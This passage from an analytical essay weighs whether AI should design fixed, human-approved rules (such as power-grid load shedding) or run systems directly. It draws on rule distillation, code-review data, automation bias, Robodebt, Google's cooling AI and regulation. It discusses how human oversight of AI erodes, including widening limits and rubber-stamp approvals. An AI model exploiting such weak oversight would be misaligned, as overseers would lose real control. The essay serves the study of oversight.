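| Exact copy of the network | 40, 50, 60, 90, 100, 110 MW | 90 MW |

One extra question closes half the gap between the fixed order and the network.

With a real network, nobody knows beforehand which questions the tree should ask, so engineers build the tree by imitation. They record what the network does in many simulated situations and fit a tree to the records. When they run the tree, its mistakes lead to situations missing from the records, so they check what the network would have done there and fit the tree again. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method, known as DAgger. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, improves on it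 by giving more weight to situations in which a mistake would do more harm.

The weighting matters because a close imitation can be a bad controller. Consider a three-question tree that disconnects B for shortages up to 50 MW, C up to 60, A and B up to 90, and all three above that. It makes the same choice as the network for 80% of shortages, but if the shortage is 45 MW, it disconnects only B's 40 MW and leaves the grid 5 MW short. The rule in the middle row of the table matches the network for only 60% of shortages, but it covers every shortage. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) likewise warns that a small tree that imitates a complicated controller may perform poorly because it makes bad use of its few questions.

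The performance lost in translation varies widely. VIPER produced a tree that matched its network's perfect score at the video game Pong, but the tree received the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the raw picture. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma et al., 2018) used a network to guide the search for a short, readable program that drove a car in a racing simulator. The program's laps took 13% longer than the network's on one track (about 62 seconds compared with 54) and 45% longer on a more difficult one (about 159 seconds compared with 110). However, the program coped better with tracks that neither had seen in training.

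A faithful tree can also grow too large to read. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) imitate networks that control a team of cooperating agents. Each tree has about 1,800 questions if a single decision can use up to 15 of them, and about 4,200 if the limit is 20. An investigator can follow one decision through 15 questions, which she couldn't do with a network, but a board couldn't understand the whole tree. Pruning helps by making the tree smaller. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches step by step and measures performance after each step, so engineers can see how much each simplification reduces performance.

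Sometimes a decision tree is limited by the kind of question it can use. If the loads on the feeders vary, an ordinary tree needs a great many questions, because each one can compare only a single quantity with a fixed number. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compares four kinds of controller, including *oblique* trees, which can combine quantities. A single question in an oblique tree can test whether feeders A and B together carry enough load to cover the shortage. An ordinary program is shorter still, since it can loop through the combinations. A poor result with one kind of readable code therefore doesn't show that readable code in general is worse.

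*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* repeats an older suggestion that networks often perform better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If so, Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace trained networks with software looks more promising. The Pong results fit this suggestion, but the racing results are harder to interpret because a better search might have found a faster program.

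### Where learned controllers lead

In drone racing, a network has beaten conventional methods outright. *Reaching the limit in autonomous racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a trained network with optimal control, in which one program plans a path and another follows it. The network flew faster and more reliably. The paper concluded that the network won because it had a better objective, not because it was better at optimising. The network could optimise race performance directly, whereas optimal control has to pass a planned path from one program to the other, which limits how the drone can respond when the air or the motors behave unexpectedly.

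Separating planning from following makes both programs easier to test, but it also slowed the drone down. This is awkward for Rivelli, who wants AI to write code in separate modules. Some of the performance lost by using readable code may come from dividing the problem into parts. If so, even a cleverer designer could not recover that loss without giving up the modules.

Fusion research is a less clear case. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained one network to control the 19 magnetic coils that shape the plasma in a Swiss fusion device. The network replaced a set of separately designed controllers, adjusted the coils 10,000 times a second, and even held two plasmas in the device at once. But conventional controllers also hold plasmas in many shapes, and a follow-up paper in 2023 still listed accuracy and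 training time as weaknesses of the learned approach. The clearest advantage was that engineers could specify a new shape without redesigning several controllers.

Both networks were finished before they went into service, and no language model could make 10,000 decisions a second. In systems this fast, the realistic alternative to readable code is a frozen network. An AI could design that too, and people could approve it. The operator may have to give up readable code, but doesn't have to connect the AI that designed the network to the machine.

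### A "poor singularity"?

Rivelli considers the objection that his scheme would produce a "poor singularity", safe but unable to govern what matters most. Fixed rules may fail to capture ill-defined domains such as climate change, the global economy and large social changes. Rules that did capture them might take too long to compute or be too complex for anyone to understand. Operators might then reluctantly turn to neural networks, which would bring back the unpredictability Rivelli wanted to avoid.

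The point about computation is weaker than it looks, because a fast rule can come close to the best answer when finding that answer would take too long. The least-load program is too slow for 40 feeders. But if no feeder carries more than 10 MW, the grid can disconnect them in any fixed order, stop as soon as they cover the shortage, and overshoot by less than 10 MW. In a 200 MW shortage, this disconnects less than 5% more load than the best answer would.

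Ill-defined goals are a deeper problem, but they affect learned controllers too. A learned controller needs a score to train on, and people can't supply one if they can't agree on what economic policy should achieve. A live AI that follows plain-language instructions might cope better by using judgement, as human officials do now. People are already the usual alternative to a fixed rule in these domains, so leaving the domains outside mediated control need not mean handing them to an AI.

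In reply, Rivelli first proposes keeping fixed algorithms for systems where safety depends on predictability and accepting methods based partly on machine learning elsewhere. This works for a dangerous but well-defined task like load shedding, but it doesn't help with an epidemic, which is both dangerous and ill defined. He adds that many real systems are complex only within limits, so it may be possible to control them well enough, if not perfectly.

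He also suggests hybrids, in which a fixed core handles safety and learned parts adjust it within set bounds. Google's system for cooling data centres worked roughly like this, with a learned controller that had to stay within operators' limits. On the example grid, the fixed-order program could aim to cover the shortage plus a safety margin, and a network could set the margin between 0 and 10 MW according to how likely a second failure seems. The hospital on H stays connected even if the network always picks 0 or always picks 10. Always picking 10 sometimes disconnects one more feeder than necessary, while always picking 0 is the same as using the ordinary rule.

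How much a hybrid gains depends on how wide the bounds are. If the network could set the margin anywhere from 0 to 100 MW, it could prepare for much larger failures, but it could also disconnect A, B and C in every shortage. If operators keep widening the bounds to improve performance, they will eventually have a learned controller that the fixed program barely restricts. The board should therefore approve the bounds as carefully as it approves the program, and treat any change to them as a new design.

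### How often can the AI rewrite the rule?

Another way to recover lost performance is to have the AI redesign the rule more often. *Autopoiesis* (2026) takes this a long way. Shen and colleagues describe it as a system in which a language model keeps rewriting the scheduling rules of an AI service while the service runs, as demand and the available machines change. A bad rule there mostly means slow answers. On a power grid with ten shortages a year, the same practice would look like this:

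| The AI rewrites the rule | Rules per year | Shortages per rule | What the AI can know when it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 1 | 10 | The general pattern of shortages |
| Every day | 365 | 0.03 | Tomorrow's weather and events |
| Every minute | 525,600 | 0.00002 | The state of the grid at that moment |

If the AI writes a rule once a year, it has to choose a policy for shortages it can't foresee, and the board has weeks to study the policy. If it writes a new rule every minute, it is effectively controlling the system directly, as it would be if it replaced a rule just before a shortage. Daily rules are harder to judge. Most would never be used in a shortage, and a board that had to read 365 a year would soon stop reading them. But the AI would know in advance which day each rule was for, so it could treat election day differently without hiding a trigger in the code.

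How much control the AI has depends on which parts of the rule it can change without a new human decision. If it may reorder A, B and C every day but can't add H, it controls which households lose power first but has no control over the hospital. The board might accept that, perhaps with a further limit on how often each feeder can come first.

A good rule also needs less frequent rewriting because it can take changing conditions as inputs. Novikov and colleagues' formula stays the same while the jobs and machines change constantly. A load-shedding program that reads the meters likewise needs no new version when the solar panels on C start producing. The AI needs to redesign the rule only when something changes that the rule doesn't measure. Suppose such changes increase needless disconnection by 0.01 MW each day. A rule that the AI replaces every year would then needlessly disconnect 1.8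 MW on average, and one it replaces every day would needlessly disconnect 0.005 MW. Replacing the rule every minute could save at most another 0.005 MW.

### Measuring the gap

Google could settle part of the question by publishing its comparison between the scheduling formula and deep reinforcement learning. For critical systems, someone would have to compare several methods fairly on one simulator of a real grid. These would be the rule now in use, the best program an AI can write, the same program with a learned part kept within fixed bounds, a learned controller, and a live AI where decisions are slow enough to allow one. Each method would need a separate team that wanted it to win, because a poor result from a neglected method would prove little.

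The organisers should report the worst 5% of cases as well as the average, and include faults that no team saw while designing. They should also run every entrant unchanged for a simulated year to find out how quickly a fixed rule goes out of date, then repeat the contest with each new generation of AI. In the two-operator game, an operator that adopts direct control expects to lose 1 to disasters, so adoption is worthwhile only if it gains more than that. If the live AI outperforms the best readable program by less than 1, separation would survive without a law.

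## Which decisions stay with people, and are they real?

A fixed rule can perform well, pass every check and still be the wrong one to adopt. Separation leaves people to decide whether to adopt it, so it protects them only if somebody is able to refuse. On the example grid, the official record would look the same whether the board approved a load-shedding rule after weeks of study or at the end of a long meeting.

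### Seven roles and what they need

Rivelli gives people more to do than the other proposals do, from setting goals and ethical limits to carrying out some procedures themselves.

| Role | Most important in | Knowledge it needs | Time it needs | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | All the proposals | Whom the system affects and what they want | Months, with public debate | To leave a problem to people |
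| Writing or auditing specifications | Proved software, certified controllers | The law, local facts and the formal language | Weeks | To halt the design until someone closes a gap |
| Choosing among designs | Drexler's services | What each option costs, and whom | Enough to compare them all | To reject every option |
| Deciding to deploy | All the proposals | What the checks covered and what they left out | Weeks | To say no and still have a working system |
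| Executing rules | Mediated control | The rule, and signs that it doesn't fit the case | Minutes per case | To pause a case and refer it upwards |
| Watching operation | Mediated control, certified controllers | How the system normally behaves | Every hour it runs | To switch to a fallback |
| Answering for failure | Aguirre's limits | Who decided what, and on what advice | Years | To decline responsibility for a design they couldn't examine |

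A role is a formality if any of the three is missing. An engineer may find a flaw in a rule but be unable to stop it, while the board that could stop it never hears about the flaw. Rivelli's "human computers" have this problem by design, since they may notice that a rule doesn't fit a case but still have to apply it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained how automating a plant can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but designers make mistakes too. They also automate the easy parts of the job and leave operators with the hard parts, which the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

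Operators also get worse at controlling a plant by hand when they rarely do it. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly, in a few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge that people rarely use is also harder to recall. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later staff would lack those skills. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

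On the example grid, the AI's rule covers shortages up to 150 MW, and the control room handles larger ones. If a larger shortage happens once every five years and five teams share the shifts, each team will face one about once in 25 years, so most of the staff will be handling their first.

Separation extends the problem from operators to designers. Today's grid engineers can judge an AI's load-shedding rule partly because they have written such rules themselves. After 20 years of AI design, the reviewers may never have written one. There is some evidence from medicine that this kind of skill fades quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) followed doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths fell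 from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed as well.

Bainbridge's analysis also supports separation. She called it an "impossible task" to check a computer's decisions in real time. The computer is faster, and if people installed it because their own judgement wasn't good enough, they have no good standard for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Under separation, people can at least examine the rule slowly and in advance. If they asked an AI to design the rule because nobody could design a good one, they still lack a standard for judging it, although a proof can supply part of that standard.

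She was more sceptical of having operators merely pass on a computer's instructions, because a machine could do that more reliably. Written procedures can't cover every case, so managers who train staff to follow instructions still have to rely on those same staff to work out what to do when the instructions don't apply.

Bainbridge's remedies include letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to use methods that operators can follow even where others would be more efficient. For AI-designed rules, the equivalent would be for the grid's engineers to write their own load-shedding rule every year and compare it with the AI's. Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. That spending is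 also the easiest to cut when nothing has gone wrong for years. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Strauch also considers them unresolved in *Ironies of Automation*, a later paper named after Bainbridge's.

### Review when the volume triples

Software companies already have to review AI designs faster than people can comfortably read them. Programmers submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the program.

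*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. It covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The main estimate of the AI's own contribution is lower, at 1.46 times.

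| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it had about 310 at the end, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. On that scale, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number that drew a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, but there were more reviewers to write them. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for careful review and to approve many of the others without comment.

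Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading. The reviewers also didn't treat the AI's code more leniently than other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality once approval has become easier. Reversals can reveal only mistakes that somebody notices, so they can miss security holes or code that is getting harder to maintain. A flaw in a load-shedding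 rule might stay hidden even longer. If it matters in one shortage out of 20 and the grid has ten shortages a year, it will take two years on average to appear.

Studies of other projects differ on how closely people review AI-assisted changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. But according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from four of the five AI agents studied drew more comments on average than human ones, even though people merged them faster. In the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and typically 8.1 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor,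 which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Review rates for "fleet operators", apparently developers who direct many agents, fell below 30%, or to 40% in projects that stayed active throughout. People had reviewed only about half of that group's changes before such agents existed, so AI doesn't fully explain the low rate. Review seems to be thinnest where a few contributors submit a great many changes, as an AI designer would.

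### A million lines and one merge button

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Over 11 days in May 2026, he had Anthropic's Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons the code was wrong.

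The new version added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading them would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. Sumner didn't try to read them all. He spent three hours working out translation guidelines with Claude, tried the process on three files, and then mostly watched the output and changed the process when he saw problems. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and tried some commands himself. He was then confident enough to commit to the new version, but not yet to release it.

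This was a real decision, even though he hadn't read most of the code. He had written the original Bun, so he knew what it should do. He also had an independent standard, a test suite that makes more than a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. And he could easily have refused, because the old version still worked.

Sumner lists 19 known errors that the translation introduced and the checks missed, all since fixed. In one, Claude gave the size of a block of memory a temporary value and wrote a comment saying so. Nobody replaced the value, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit. Rivelli wants AI to explain its code in comments, but an accurate comment helps only if somebody acts on it. Willison (2026) later found traces of the Rust version in the installed copy of Claude Code,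 Anthropic's programming agent, and concluded that this version was running on millions of devices.

A new load-shedding rule would be harder to judge, because there would be no old program whose behaviour it had to match. Sumner's account also counts against Rivelli's expectation that the need for constant supervision will protect engineers' jobs. One engineer supervised the translation in less than two weeks, and Sumner thinks that doing it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.

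### What an approval rate can't tell

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests. Careful and careless users could both have that approval rate. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 requests are harmful, and two users each reject 70 requests, so both approve 93%. The careful user might reject 45 harmful requests and, by mistake, 25 harmless ones, while the careless user, rejecting at random, would stop only three or four of the harmful ones.

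Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be sensible for programming, where people can undo most mistakes, but stepping in after a relay has cut power to a hospital would be too late to prevent the outage.

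Approval rates don't show how well people catch a machine's errors, but experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, measure this directly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists supposed AI suggestions for classifying breast scans, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Training people to be critical doesn't seem to remove the effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had each had 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received sound advice from a language model scored 85% for their diagnoses, compared with 73% for those whose advice contained errors in half the cases.

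The radiologists saw the machine's answer before giving their own. The grid's board could instead write down what a good rule should do, and which outcomes would be unacceptable, before opening the AI's design. The members could then compare the design with their own criteria.

### A fixed rule that officials adopted

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no advanced AI, but it tests much of what Rivelli proposes. The procedure was fixed and simple, and an elected government adopted it. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains that the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010–11, and that it relied heavily on "income averaging". This method spread a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights, although entitlement depended on what the person actually earned in each one.

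Suppose a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, 13 fortnights in all. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13, when she earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The rule therefore treats her as having hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits:

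```
Supposed overpayment per fortnight:  0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 450
Supposed debt:                       13 × 450 = 5,850
Actual debt:                         0
```

Two people with identical papers would get identical demands, and anyone could check the sum by hand. The decisions were still wrong, even though they were not "whimsical" in Rivelli's sense.

By late 2016, the government was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. Spending one hour checking each notice would have required more than 500 full-time officials. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), which followed a public inquiry that heard 115 witnesses,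 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and described how the scheme had made people feel like criminals.

Robodebt's goal of recovering real overpayments was legitimate, but its specification was wrong because it replaced fortnightly earnings with an average. Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that people knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. This makes the error different from a requirement that nobody thought of.

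The decision to deploy Robodebt failed because the people with the knowledge and the people with the power didn't act together. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the commission criticised Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, for not properly investigating the use of averaging. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the human services department, knew the proposal to ministers was misleading and stayed silent. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

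The people monitoring the scheme in operation then failed to stop it for much longer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts that it faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the Australian Government kept it running until November 2019. The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging. In its response to the inquiry, the government acknowledged that checks and balances should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

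An AI designer might not have helped. If officials had asked for a way to find overpayments from annual tax data, an AI could have proposed the same average, and ministers who wanted the savings would have had the same reasons to adopt it. Rivelli's later requirement that officials revise a procedure when its results depart from expectations would have helped only if someone had written down the right expectations. If people expect only that a scheme will recover money, it can appear successful even when nobody owes that money.

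### Who writes the prompt?

Rivelli considers the objection that his proposal leads to a technocratic dystopia, safe but over-regulated and joyless. He would keep creative and social life free of algorithms. He also replies that he doesn't want to maximise algorithmic control, and that an uncontrolled AGI with the wrong goals could be far more dystopian. Both replies are reasonable, but they offer little to people who depend on the essential services he would let algorithms govern, such as benefit payments. Someone with a false debt of A$5,850 needs a way to challenge the rule, and freedom in art or friendship doesn't give her one.

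He leaves open who controls the AI's prompts, but compares that control to political leaders' long-standing control of nuclear weapons, which threaten everyone's existence. He thinks that even the worst case under mediated control is unlikely to be more dangerous than the nuclear situation already is, and that better designs might reduce some existing dangers.

The comparison is about catastrophe, but whoever writes the prompt can also greatly influence ordinary decisions. Suppose districts A, B and C each have one vote on which feeder the grid should disconnect first. No district wants to be first. Many people in A work in C, so A would rather have B go first. For similar reasons, B would rather have C go first, and C would rather have A. An official asks the AI for two rules and puts them to a vote.

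| Rules the official asks for | A's vote | B's vote | C's vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first or B first | B first | A first | A first | A first |
| B first or C first | B first | C first | B first | B first |
| C first or A first | C first | C first | A first | C first |

Every vote is free and every result has a majority, yet the official can get any of the three outcomes by choosing what to ask for. Officials could do this long before AI, but an AI that can produce a finished rule for any request makes it easy to try many prompts and show voters only the convenient results. Publishing every prompt and every resulting design would expose this. Letting the opposition submit its own prompts would go further, though districts considering all three rules would still need a fair way to break the deadlock.

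### Testing whether people can say no

People already knew about the flaw in Robodebt, so a test of whether reviewers can find hidden flaws, like the one proposed earlier for specifications, would not have caught what went wrong. The test has to cover the decision itself. A grid operator could submit a faulty rule that promises savings the finance department has already put into next year's budget. An outside auditor would know about the exercise, but the board and its engineers would not. The auditor would check whether the engineers' objection reached the board in writing and whether the board then rejected the rule. If the board adopted it anyway, the auditor would stop it before it reached the relays.

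Past refusals are also evidence of whether a board is really deciding. If it considers 20 designs a year and about 5% deserve rejection, the chance that all 100 designs over five years deserve approval is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If the board approves all 100, either the designer is much better than the board assumed or the board isn't really deciding.

The board also needs to be able to cope with the consequences of refusing, as Sumner could. A grid operator could keep its previous load-shedding rule installed and switch back to it for a week every year. If the engineers no longer know how to switch back, the board can't realistically withdraw the new rule, whatever its legal powers.

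People outside the organisation can correct a bad decision if they know the rule and have somewhere to complain. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the Robodebt commission recommended opening the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to expert scrutiny, having a public body audit those decisions, and giving the people affected a clear way to seek review. The government agreed only to consider a legal framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

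Fixed rules make it easier to find everyone affected by an error. If a woman shows that a fixed rule gave her a debt she didn't owe, officials can run the same rule on everyone's records and find all the others with the same error, whereas a chatbot's wrong decision in one case reveals little about anyone else's. A deployment decision is much more likely to be real if one successful appeal obliges officials to do this search and to suspend the rule until they have finished.

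## Does competition wear the separation away?

A grid board that can refuse a faulty rule today may lose that power if operators elsewhere do better by letting AI run their systems. The sceptics' argument that this will happen is mostly theoretical, but it can be checked against what companies and regulators have since done. In one well-documented case, an AI at Google's data centres went from giving advice to running the equipment in two years.

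### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Servers give off a lot of heat, and staff can combine the settings on the cooling equipment in a huge number of ways. In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that machine learning had cut the cooling bill by 40%. The AI then only made recommendations, and data centre managers decided whether to apply them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

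Two years later, Google let the AI adjust the equipment itself. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the data centres' staff had found the recommendations useful but too much work to carry out and supervise, and had asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. Every five minutes, the new system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how various actions would affect energy use, and picks the actions that use the least energy within a set of safety limits. If a person needed five minutes to check and carry out each of these 288 daily decisions, the job would take all 24 hours.

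The clearest gain from direct control was in staff time. It did not obviously save more energy than advice had. The improvement over the period before AI control was 12% at first and about 30% nine months later, whereas Google had reported 40% for the recommendations. The 30% and 40% figures may have different baselines, and Gamble and Gao kept the AI within a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

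Google built in eight safeguards. The AI discards any action whose effect it cannot predict with confidence and checks the rest against limits the operators have set. A control system at the data centre checks the instructions again before carrying them out. If the AI breaks a limit anyway, the equipment switches to a neutral state. Staff can also end AI control at any time, and the cooling then runs on ordinary written rules.

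This is weaker evidence against separation than it first appears, because Google had not tried separation here. The 2016 system only made recommendations, and its users gave it up because they had to carry out each one themselves. Under separation, the AI would have written a better cooling program, and engineers would have installed it once. The staff had already learned from the AI to spread the cooling load across more machines, which a fixed program could easily do.

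One of the operators, Dan Fuenffinger, was impressed that the AI had learned to exploit winter weather to produce colder water. "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," he said. That is true of a rule that nobody revises, but an AI could write an improved rule before every winter. Gamble and Gao report no comparison with such a rule. Google later kept AI out of direct control in another system, choosing a readable formula over a neural network to assign computing jobs to machines.

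Gamble and Gao also don't mention any rival. Staff wanted less work, and a monopoly would have had the same reason to reduce it. If convenience is enough to end human approval, protecting operators from competition won't preserve that approval. Supporters of separation should also worry about Google's plan to widen the AI's limits as the technology matures. Each widening transfers some decisions from the people who set the limits to the AI, and no single step looks like handing over control.

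### Where companies use AI agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. It defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. The share of organisations scaling up agents in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with revenues above $1 billion, and stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

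Few of these agents seem to work with machinery. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks the survey down by activity. Respondents were most likely to report scaling agents in IT (12%) and least likely in manufacturing (3%). The 3% is a share of all respondents, many of whose organisations manufacture nothing, so the share among manufacturers is probably higher. But an agent used in manufacturing may only order parts or write reports.

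The survey gives mixed support to the sceptics' economic argument. Large organisations quickly expanded their use of agents, but the share of all respondents who credit AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The profits may take longer to appear. Companies may also be adopting agents because others are, which would be worse for separation. In the two-operator game, operators give up separation only if direct control brings a gain, whereas a company that copies others might give it up without gaining anything.

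The same survey shows that competition is spreading the use of AI for design. Of the respondents, 32% said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Unless the new software contains an AI model, the AI's work ends when the program is finished. Cost also favours this arrangement. About 20% said operating costs had limited their use of AI. An operator that uses AI to write a fixed load-shedding rule pays for the AI only when it wants a new rule, while one that lets an AI decide every five minutes pays for 105,120 decisions a year.

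CISA and ASD's ACSC describe current and potential uses of AI in industrial control. Companies typically use language models in their business offices, sometimes on data copied from the plant. They use smaller predictive models closer to the machinery, mainly to detect faults and plan maintenance. Some programmable logic controllers, the small computers that operate valves, motors and breakers, already run pre-trained models that help balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Equipment makers also sell devices with built-in models that predict how a grid's frequency will change.

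Learned components have therefore reached live control, but mostly as narrow models trained beforehand. The agencies don't estimate how common these components are, and there seems to be no public count of power grids on which an AI chooses the actions. Without that count, nobody can tell whether separation is eroding on power grids, where it matters most.

### What the rules forbid

Rules can stop competition from eroding the separation only if breaking them costs more than direct control earns. Three of the most relevant sets of rules differ greatly in this respect.

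| | What it forbids | Whom it binds | How authorities enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation certification | Carrying passengers with equipment that no authority has approved | Aircraft makers and airlines | They withhold or withdraw the certificate |
| 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control | Nothing | Nobody (it advises owners and operators of critical infrastructure) | They can't |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI that people can't effectively oversee | Companies that supply the AI, with related duties for those that use it | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, once the duties apply |

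**Aviation.** An authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner before it can carry passengers, and must also approve significant changes to its software. For software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, manufacturers normally follow the DO-178C standard. They must trace the code to written requirements and show by testing that each condition in it can change the result.

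Suppose a load-shedding program had to meet this standard and contained the line "disconnect C if the shortage exceeds 90 MW and C is a net load". Engineers would need to test it with both conditions true, with only the shortage condition true, and with only the net-load condition true. The program must disconnect C in the first test and leave it connected in the other two. Comparing the first test with each of the others shows that both conditions affect the result.

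A neural network has no such lines, so it is hard to certify in this way. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A fixed product gives an authority something definite to approve, whoever designed it. A manufacturer that skipped approval would gain no advantage over its rivals, because it couldn't sell the aircraft.

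Competition can still weaken the approval process. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to keep up with Airbus's A320neo. The aircraft included a fixed program, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In its 2020 report, the US House transportation committee blamed commercial pressure, among other things, and criticised the FAA for delegating so much of the certification work to Boeing. No AI controlled either aircraft and MCAS did what its designers had specified, so the separation was intact, but the human check that makes it worth having failed.

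The guidance on AI in industrial control from CISA and its partners is close to the spirit of separation. The agencies advise operators to ask whether an established technology would do before they consider AI, and to make sure that any process using AI can return to ordinary automation or manual control. But they also state that all of the guidance is voluntary, so an operator that ignores it and cuts costs faces no penalty under it.

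The agencies also allow for AI that is "actively updating control logic", for which they recommend safety thresholds and points where people can intervene. They set no limit on how often an AI may update the logic, so an operator could follow the advice and still let an AI replace the load-shedding rule every few minutes, as long as the new rules stayed within the thresholds.

Some older rules are stricter, although they weren't written with AI in mind. NERC's load-shedding standard is compulsory in most of North America, and violations can lead to large fines. Planning coordinators must show in simulations that their programme can cope with a shortage of up to 25% of the load, and reassess the design at least every five years. This is easy for a fixed order such as A, B, C. It would be much harder to show that the simulations represent what a live AI will do if it might choose differently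 each time, so the standard favours a fixed rule.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it, and they must be aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and decisions about eligibility for public benefits.

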